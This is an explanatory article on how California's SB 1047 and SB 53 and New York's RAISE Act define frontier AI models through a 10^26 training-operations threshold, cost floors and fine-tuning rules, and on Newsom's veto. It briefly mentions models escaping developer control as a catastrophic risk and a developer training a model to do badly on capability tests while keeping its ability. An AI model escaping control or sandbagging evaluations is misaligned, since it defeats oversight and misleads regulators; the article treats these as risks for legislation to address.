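# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier AI model

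## Training operations and the three bills

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills on frontier AI models, the industry's name for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

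The bills address rare and very large harms rather than everyday ones such as bias in hiring software. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition.

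Most AI models couldn't cause the harms these bills address, so each bill needs a rule for identifying the few that might. All three use the number of operations performed in training the model, and set the threshold at 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). They differ in which operations they count and in whether a company's spending or revenue also matters.

### What an operation is

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. In training, the developer's chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the real continuation, and adjust each parameter slightly to improve the next prediction. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is one operation. In its analysis of an early version of SB 1047, the California Senate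 Judiciary Committee gave the unit as "integer or floating-point operations (FLOP)", which covers arithmetic on both whole numbers (integers) and numbers with a decimal point (floating-point).

The bills count the total number of operations over the whole of training, however long it takes. Some law-firm notes on these bills wrongly describe the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. They confuse the total with FLOPS, which engineers use to mean floating-point operations per second, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip of 2023 and 2024, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so reaching 10^26 a second would take a hundred billion of them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 40% of its rated speed would reach a total of 10^26 in about 29 days, and a cluster half that size would take about 58.

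For the usual kind of language model there is a simple way to estimate the total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation, which has been the standard rough estimate since.

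Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example, because Meta published both of the numbers that the sum needs. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens.

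Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. For these models, the calculation should include only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Mistakenly using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, which is about 18 times too high.

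The rule is still an estimate. It leaves out some of the arithmetic a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text, and any work the chips repeat after a fault. These omissions matter only for a model close to the threshold. A bigger limitation is that the rule describes a single pass of ordinary training over a body of text, and developers now do substantial further work on a model after that.

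### Kinds of training

The *original training run*, which engineers usually call pretraining, is the first large run, which turns random parameters into a general model. The developer trains the model to predict a very broad collection of data, such as web pages, books and computer code. The Llama and DeepSeek sums above are for runs of this kind.

*Fine-tuning* means further adjusting a trained model's weights on additional data, usually a much smaller and more selective set than the original training data. A developer may fine-tune a model on examples of good answers so that it behaves like an assistant. A hospital supplier might fine-tune another developer's model on medical notes.

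In *reinforcement learning*, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, such as writing a proof or a working program, rather than by copying text. A person or another program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the arithmetic goes into producing the attempts, and it is unclear whether that part counts as training.

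*Knowledge distillation* is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that the smaller model gains similar abilities. The smaller model may take far fewer operations to train than the larger one did. If the law counts only the smaller model's own training, a quite capable model can stay well under the threshold.

### The bills from 2024 to 2026

The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an AI safety order published in the Federal Register. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, but by then the figure was already in state legislation.

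According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024, passed the California Senate on 21 May, and passed the Assembly in amended form on 28 August. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, dates final passage to 29 August and traces some of the bill's concepts to the 2023 order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reported that his concerns included which models the bill covered, so the definition was part of the reason the bill failed.

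SB 53 was California's second attempt. Its sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) confirms.

New York's RAISE Act exists in two different versions. The legislature passed the first in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, having already agreed changes with the legislature. In a memorandum attached to the bill, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The changes were made through a chapter amendment, a regular New York procedure in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then passes a second one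 to alter it. The second bill, S8828, repealed the article that the first had created and replaced it with a new one. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

The definitions changed substantially between the 2025 and 2026 texts, and summaries sometimes get the change wrong. Wiley Rein lists the computing threshold as one of the amendment's additions. But a note on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, describes the 2025 text as already containing the 10^26 threshold, along with a training cost test and a separate rule for distilled models. The revenue test was the new element in 2026. The 2025 text never took effect because it was replaced before its effective date.

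New York is preparing to apply the 2026 text. Hochul's office announced on 10 November that a registration portal for large developers had opened, according to its statement in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

### What a covered company has to do

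SB 1047 would have been the most demanding of the three. According to the California Legislature's summary, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before starting to train a covered model. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) also lists annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure, and both divide developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is, roughly, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company whose largest model falls just short of the 10^26 threshold has none of the obligations in the table below, whatever the model can do.

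| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 | RAISE Act, 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
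| Publish, follow and yearly review a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes, with renewal at least every two years |

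Both laws also forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate text covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and then hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under that clause.

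### Federal action and court cases up to December 2026

The Trump administration has spent a year trying to displace state AI laws but has so far not changed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two later steps, a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July. Under the proposed statement, federal regulation would override some conflicting state laws. None of these documents is a statute, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

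Another federal order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, creates its own class of "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials will identify these models by classified tests of their cyber abilities, with no mention of an operation count. The scheme is technically voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, and it does not change the state definitions.

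There is no reported court ruling against SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of the start of December. The closest cases concern other laws. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, xAI is also fighting a California law on disclosing training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that this is a different statute from SB 53 and that the trial court refused to block it. In November, advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing new models. Their suit, covered in the Associated Press story *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* on Boston 25 News, relies on California's unfair competition law.

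Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The leading bill now is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. It is unclear from the quoted phrase alone whether "new" would exempt laws already enacted.

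However, the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan is rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If Congress passed her version, any parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act at least as strict as the federal law would stay in force.

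## SB 1047: counting operations and training cost

SB 1047 combined the 10^26 threshold with a test of training cost and had a separate rule for fine-tuned models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

### The case for counting operations

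Wiener's main public argument was that the bill had a narrow scope. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said when he announced the cost test, as Transformer reported in *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Shortly before the final vote, he called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill", according to Fortune (2024). The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, claimed that the bill would apply only to models larger than any that existed at the time.

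SB 1047's duties began before training, so a developer had to know in advance whether its model would be covered. A developer can't test what a model can do before it exists, but it can estimate the number of operations training will take from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest version of this argument. It points out that companies already estimate this number carefully to plan their budgets, because large training runs are expensive.

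The number of operations used in training is also hard to disguise. If a law covered only models that scored above some level on a set of tests, a company could avoid it by choosing favourable tests, or by training its model to do badly on them while keeping the underlying ability. To stay below a limit on operations, the company would have to train less, and with the same methods it would get a less capable model. Outsiders can do some checking too, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or training data. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one.

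The last argument for counting operations is that training cost rises with them. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out most startups and university groups even without a separate exemption for them.

However, Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but none of these links is exact. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Better methods gradually reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability, which further weakens the link between compute and risk.

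So they recommend using the count only as an "initial filter" to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of those models should then determine most of the precautions. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration before going on to a fuller study.

SB 1047 mostly followed this pattern. A developer above the threshold had to assess its model, and the bill banned release only if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. But Heim and Koessler also want developers to be able to drop precautions once tests show that a model is safe, as the EU's AI Act allows. Early versions of SB 1047 included a similar exemption for models whose developers could rule out hazardous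 capabilities, but amendments in the Assembly's privacy committee removed it in June 2024. Under the final bill, a company would have had to undergo annual audits even if its model had passed every test. On Heim and Koessler's argument, a first filter can't justify that requirement.

### What counted as a covered model

The enrolled bill is the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. In that text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model could become a "covered model" in two ways:

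- Through its own training, if this took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and the cost of those operations exceeded $100 million.
- Through fine-tuning, if someone fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the cost of those operations exceeded $10 million.

The developer would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", rather than from its actual spending. A company that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount would have used the same market price as everyone else. Salaries and data purchases didn't count. Because the price at the start of training applied, a later fall in prices could not take a model back out of the law. The calculation would not have needed advance approval. Both dollar amounts were to rise with inflation from 2026.

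The bill used a similar calculation to set its largest fines. The maximum fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. Using market prices makes it harder for a company to manipulate the figure through its own accounts.

Opponents still thought the cost test was unworkable. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a think tank, published a coalition letter in June arguing that it is "not always straightforward to say what a training run for a model costs". Using market prices removes part of that difficulty, because no one has to divide a company's spending between projects. But it leaves open which chips and rental contracts set the "average" price, which matters a good deal for models near the threshold.

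The fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. A company that downloaded the weights of a covered model and fine-tuned it with 4 × 10^25 operations would have spent roughly $50 million at mid-2024 prices, so it would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the developer's duties. The same fine-tuning on a model below the threshold would not have met the rule.

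### Whether a developer's own later training counted

The bill had no rule on whether to add a developer's own later training to the original run. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would exceed it alone.

The final text supports both readings. It applies to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and in ordinary usage reinforcement learning is part of training. It also defines a model weight as a number that is "adjusted through training", and later training adjusts the same numbers. But it defines a developer as someone who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, and it calls the 10^26 figure the "initial compute threshold", which suggests that only the original run counts. The definition of fine-tuning doesn't settle the question,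 because it applies only to adjusting models that are already covered, or copies of them.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the broader view, at least for the cost test, and read the $100 million as including the developer's own fine-tuning.

Heim and Koessler think a law should count only the original training run, for three reasons. The research linking operations to performance is based on original runs, so there is little evidence about what a combined total would predict. Fine-tuning also used few operations, usually about 1% of the original run's total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Finally, many companies fine-tune the same model, often repeatedly, so if fine-tuning counted, each version would need a new count and perhaps new tests.

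They accept that later training and other improvements can have the same effect as multiplying the original training compute by 5 to 20. But they would allow for this when choosing the threshold and testing the finished model, rather than by adding the operations together. Their second reason depended on how developers worked in 2024. If later training adds 1% to the total, SB 1047's omission affects only models that fall just short of 10^26 operations. If it adds a third or more, the omission could decide whether a leading model is covered. SB 53 later settled the point with an explicit rule.

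### How the definition changed in 2024

The bill had no dollar test when Wiener introduced it in February. Legislators rewrote the definition several times over the next six months.

| Version | Which models were covered | When a fine-tuned model stopped being the original developer's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| March | Over 10^26 operations, or expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks | No amount of fine-tuning was enough |
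| Early June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Fine-tuning took more than 25% of the original model's operations |
| Later in June | The same | Fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August (final) | The same | Fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million |

The March performance test allowed for improving methods, since a model that matched one trained with 10^26 operations while using a third as many would still have been covered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) gives the wording of this version and notes that Wiener agreed to remove the words "in 2024", which had been left in the definition by mistake. The words were confusing, and a law-firm note on JD Supra about the February text describes covered models as those trained with more than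 10^26 operations in 2024.

According to Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the test just before the June changes was still whether a model would match the performance that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. This standard of ability was fixed, but models could meet it with fewer operations as methods improved.

Under the performance test, developers would have had to predict a model's benchmark results before training it. Heim and Koessler regard such forecasts as unreliable, and even a finished model's results can change with the wording of the questions. The test would have followed ability more closely, but companies would have found it much harder to know whether they were covered.

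In June, Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million floor. Each change narrowed the bill, since a model now had to meet both the operations threshold and the cost floor. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, thought the floor was the most damaging change: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so developers can train larger models without reaching the floor.

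The other June change concerned responsibility for fine-tuned models. Under earlier versions, a company that released a model's weights might have remained responsible for anything others built from them. The 25% rule transferred responsibility to a company that fine-tuned the model, if it did enough fine-tuning. That company needed to know how many operations the original model had taken to apply the rule, so the amendments also required the original developer to provide that number.

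Within weeks the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The two thresholds are equal when the original model was trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^27, the 25% rule would have required 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, more than eight times the fixed amount. The fixed threshold is easier to apply, but as original models grow, responsibility transfers after fine-tuning with a smaller share of the original training operations.

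Amendments made in August added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Mowshowitz attributes them largely to suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

### Derivatives and an apparent gap

A fine-tuned model that didn't become a covered model in its own right could still be a "covered model derivative". The category mattered because the original developer had duties towards derivatives as well as towards the model itself. It had to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm, for example. The final list had four entries:

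- An unmodified copy of a covered model.
- A copy with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools.
- A copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.
- A copy combined with other software.

Suppose a company downloads a covered model and spends $2 million fine-tuning it on biology papers. The result isn't a new covered model, because the fine-tuning cost less than the $10 million minimum. The entry for fine-tuned copies has the same minimum, so it doesn't apply either. The result also isn't an unmodified copy or a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning. Unless the company also combined the model with other software, the result doesn't seem to fit any of the bill's categories.

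This would have been the normal case. With an H100 rented at $1.80 an hour and running at 40% of its rated speed, $10 million pays for about 8 × 10^24 operations, so the entry for fine-tuned copies would have covered only fine-tuning that used between 8 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations would typically take about 10^24 operations, which would cost around $1.3 million at that price.

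The gap between the two definitions looks like a drafting error. In the June text, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative up to 3 × 10^25 operations and a new covered model from that point on, which left no gap. In August, the drafters added "exceeds ten million dollars" to both definitions. To avoid a gap, the derivative definition should have covered fine-tuning that took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *or* cost no more than $10 million.

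People who followed the bill closely read it as if it had no such gap. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, and adds that anyone who spends less than $10 million on computing for fine-tuning has no obligations. Mowshowitz assigns cheap fine-tunes to the original developer. Both readings are sensible and probably reflect what the legislature wanted, but neither matches the wording of the list.

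Even if the bill had not been vetoed, the gap might not have mattered much in court. The bill required liberal interpretation in line with its purposes, which would have given a judge some room to close the gap. Several duties also applied without any minimum cost. The developer's safety protocol had to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", which included all fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A disaster involving a cheaply modified copy could still count as one that the original covered model had "materially enabled". The duties that depended on the word "derivative", such as reporting incidents with modified copies under the developer's control, would have been more open to dispute.

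### When the cost floor excludes a 10^26 model

The floor's effect depends on how much it costs to perform 10^26 operations. The H100's rated speed is about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, one chip does this much in an hour:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations

A total of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70.2 million H100-hours, which would cost $100 million at about $1.42 an hour. A model trained with just over 10^26 operations is covered only if the price is higher than that. At lower prices, only training runs that use more operations reach the $100 million floor.

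In 2024 it was already unclear whether a training run of 10^26 operations would cost more than the bill's $100 million floor. Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they considered rather optimistic. At the same price, chips running at 40% of their rated speed would bring the cost to $126 million. The $70 million estimate implies about 39 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to run at over 70% of its 16-bit rating or use a faster number format. The bill specified neither a chip nor a working speed, so two developers could have made defensible estimates for the same training run and reached opposite conclusions about whether the law applied.

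In 2025, cloud companies mostly advertised H100s at about $2 to $4 an hour, with lower prices for long contracts. At those prices, 10^26 operations on H100s would have cost $140 million to $280 million, above the $100 million floor. Mowshowitz had expected the cost to fall below $100 million by the end of 2024, and on this calculation it hadn't. But newer chips change the result. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit format. Both chips are rated twice as fast in an 8-bit format, which some developers now use for much of their training.

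| Chip and number format | Hours for 10^26 operations at 40% of rated speed | Hourly price below which the model escapes |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $6.48 |

The 8-bit rows probably overstate the saving, since developers usually keep some steps in a more precise format, but advertised B200 prices in 2025 started at around $3 an hour. Only a developer using the newest chips could reasonably have concluded that 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million. Cheaper rentals or faster chips would exempt more models of that size from the bill.

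The largest models would probably have remained covered for years. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which is growth of about 40% a year. The operations used in the largest training runs were growing about fourfold each year. If both trends continued, the number of operations needed to reach the cost threshold would have risen much more slowly than the number used to train the largest models. The models that escaped coverage would have been those slightly behind the largest, which could match an earlier covered model but cost less to train.

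The International Center for Law & Economics saw this as unfair competition. A company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained a similar one six months later might be treated differently because computing had become cheaper. There is also a safety objection, since a fall in chip prices makes a given model affordable to more people without making it less dangerous. The floor protects smaller companies from compliance costs, as Wiener intended, by exempting some models that may be as capable as those the bill covers.

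Critics in the investment industry went further and argued that any fixed number would soon be out of date. In an interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Anjney Midha agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that adding a dollar amount made the operation threshold obsolete. The interviewer had also claimed that a Macintosh G4, a home computer from 1999, would have been a national security threat by the bill's standards. This again confuses speed with total operations. At about a billion operations a second, a G4 would need about three billion years to reach 10^26. Midha's answer is more defensible, at least when computing is cheap enough that the dollar floor determines which models are covered.

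From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed both operation figures by regulation, but not the dollar amounts. Because a model had to exceed both an operation figure and a dollar amount to be covered, once $100 million bought more than 10^26 operations, the agency could have raised the effective threshold but not lowered it.

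## The veto: why Newsom rejected a size threshold

Newsom's veto letter to the State Senate, dated 29 September 2024, mainly criticized how SB 1047 selected models. Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He saw the dispute as whether to base the threshold on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

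### What Newsom objected to

He made four claims against the bill's approach:

- A law that covers only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".
- Smaller, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.
- The bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. It therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems.
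- Regulation has to keep pace with the technology and should draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom's worry about false security depends on his claim that small models can also be dangerous, since the public would lose nothing by ignoring harmless ones. Together, these points imply that the bill covered too little. His complaint that it regulated even the basic functions of large models implies that it covered too much, since a large model that only answers customer service questions would have had the same legal status as one running a power station.

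Readers immediately noticed that Newsom seemed to fault the bill for being both too broad and too narrow. The legal news site JURIST titled its article *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) but opened it by reporting that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad". Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

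The two views are consistent. A minimum driving age keeps some careful teenagers off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. Any rule that uses an easily measured quantity in place of what it is meant to address will produce both kinds of error. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* gave the veto this charitable reading, pointing out that small models sometimes handle medical records or electrical grids, while big ones sometimes do low-risk work.

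But the argument has two weaknesses. First, Newsom's complaints would require opposite remedies. To cover small models, the state would have to regulate more companies, including the startups that the $100 million floor was meant to spare. But Newsom also worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, and he didn't explain how a law could cover small models without doing that.

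Newsom's argument also conflated different kinds of harm. The setting in which a company uses a model is a good guide to the risk of biased hiring or a wrong diagnosis, but a poor guide to whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because an attacker can ask an ordinary chatbot. SB 1047 was about mass casualties and very large losses. Setting still matters for some of those harms, since even a modest model could do enormous damage if it controlled a power grid, but the bill's supporters feared the chatbot case most.

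Newsom also overstated what the bill would have done to basic functions. The bill's main duties applied to the company that trained the model. A shop that used a covered model for customer service would not have had these duties, although the developer might have passed on some of its costs.

### Hooker's case against a fixed threshold

Newsom cited no research on thresholds, but two months earlier Sara Hooker had made a detailed academic argument for his position in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). She concludes that thresholds like 10^26 are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models and so has a commercial interest in how they are regulated. But her argument doesn't depend on her employer, and most of it can be checked.

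Hooker first points to small models that beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score from a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. She attributes these results to cleaner data, better training methods and distillation from larger models, which all reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance.

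The bills count operations, however, and the gap in operations is much smaller than the gap in parameters. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb from the first section, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. The weaker model still used about five times as many operations, so the example supports Hooker. But both models were far below 10^26, so the comparison doesn't show how models just under the threshold compare with those above it.

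Her next argument is about prediction, and I think it gives the best sense to Newsom's odd phrase about trajectory analysis.

Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's prediction error will fall as training grows, but they are much worse at forecasting which abilities will appear. Many of the published trends rest on fewer than 100 models. Models have improved quite predictably with scale at writing code, but erratically at other tasks. Nobody can therefore identify a dangerous ability that appears at 10^26 operations, and Hooker found no policy that justified its choice of number. When she wrote, no model in public use had reached 10^26.

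Hooker also argues that the count leaves out much of what makes a finished model useful or dangerous. Two models with the same count get the same legal treatment even if only one has had safety training. With little or no extra training, a developer can let a model search the web, give it tools, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. A user can paste whole books of specialist material into a model that accepts long inputs. She cites an estimate that such improvements are worth 5 to 20 times the original training compute, a range Heim and Koessler also accept.

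*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) goes further in arguing that a limit on training operations loses much of its purpose if a model below the threshold can match one above it by doing more computing each time someone uses it. But counting those later operations would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer ran it. The gains from extra computing also have limits, since an older model given 100,000 times more per question might not be able to use most of it.

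Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, distinguishes the link between compute and capability from the link between capability and risk. Better measurement of models could make up for the weakness of the first link but not of the second.

Hooker proposes a remedy that isn't in Newsom's letter. She would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one, so that regulators examine roughly the top 5–10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The European Union's poverty line moves in a similar way, because it is set at 60% of median income. A percentage rule would keep pace with the technology, but it would have worked poorly in SB 1047, because a developer can't know before training how its model will rank against others released that year. It would also select some models even in a year when none was dangerous.

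Her essay also shows how hard it is to write a rule for small, specialised models. Biden's 2023 order had a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 had no equivalent. According to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold without presenting a clearly different risk from its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

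### Regulating systems instead of models

Other critics thought any definition of a dangerous model was a mistake. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this case in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagines a legislator in 1984 who foresees that criminals will use computer chips in bombs and hidden cameras, and so requires Intel to certify its chips as safe. Intel couldn't do so, because the danger depends on the device someone builds around the chip. Lee thinks the same is true of AI models, and that lawmakers should ask narrower questions about particular products, such as self-driving cars or hiring software.

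The L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, welcomed the veto on similar grounds. It objected to regulating the technology "rather than its high-risk applications".

Lee's analogy works well for harms that need a product around the model, but less well when the model itself supplies the dangerous part. A chip contains no instructions for making a pathogen, but a capable enough model might produce them in any chat window. A reader replying to Lee also argued that rules on finished products may come too late, because once a developer has released a model's weights, people can copy, modify and hide them.

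Lee concedes that rules on uses could be stricter. This was the main fear of Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded critic of SB 1047, who pointed to California's requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI. Such a law applies to ordinary businesses that have never trained a model.

Lee also suggests a more specific reason for the veto: the bill's rules on derivatives could have discouraged companies from releasing their models' weights. A few days before the veto, Newsom said he was worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". This is a coherent objection to the bill's duties, but it doesn't support the complaint that the bill covered too few models.

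### The supporters' replies

Senator Scott Wiener rejected the charge that the bill lacked evidence as "patently absurd". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill. The statement lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, among its supporters. Their support is good evidence that the risks deserve attention, but it doesn't show that 10^26 was the right threshold, and Hooker found no justification for that number.

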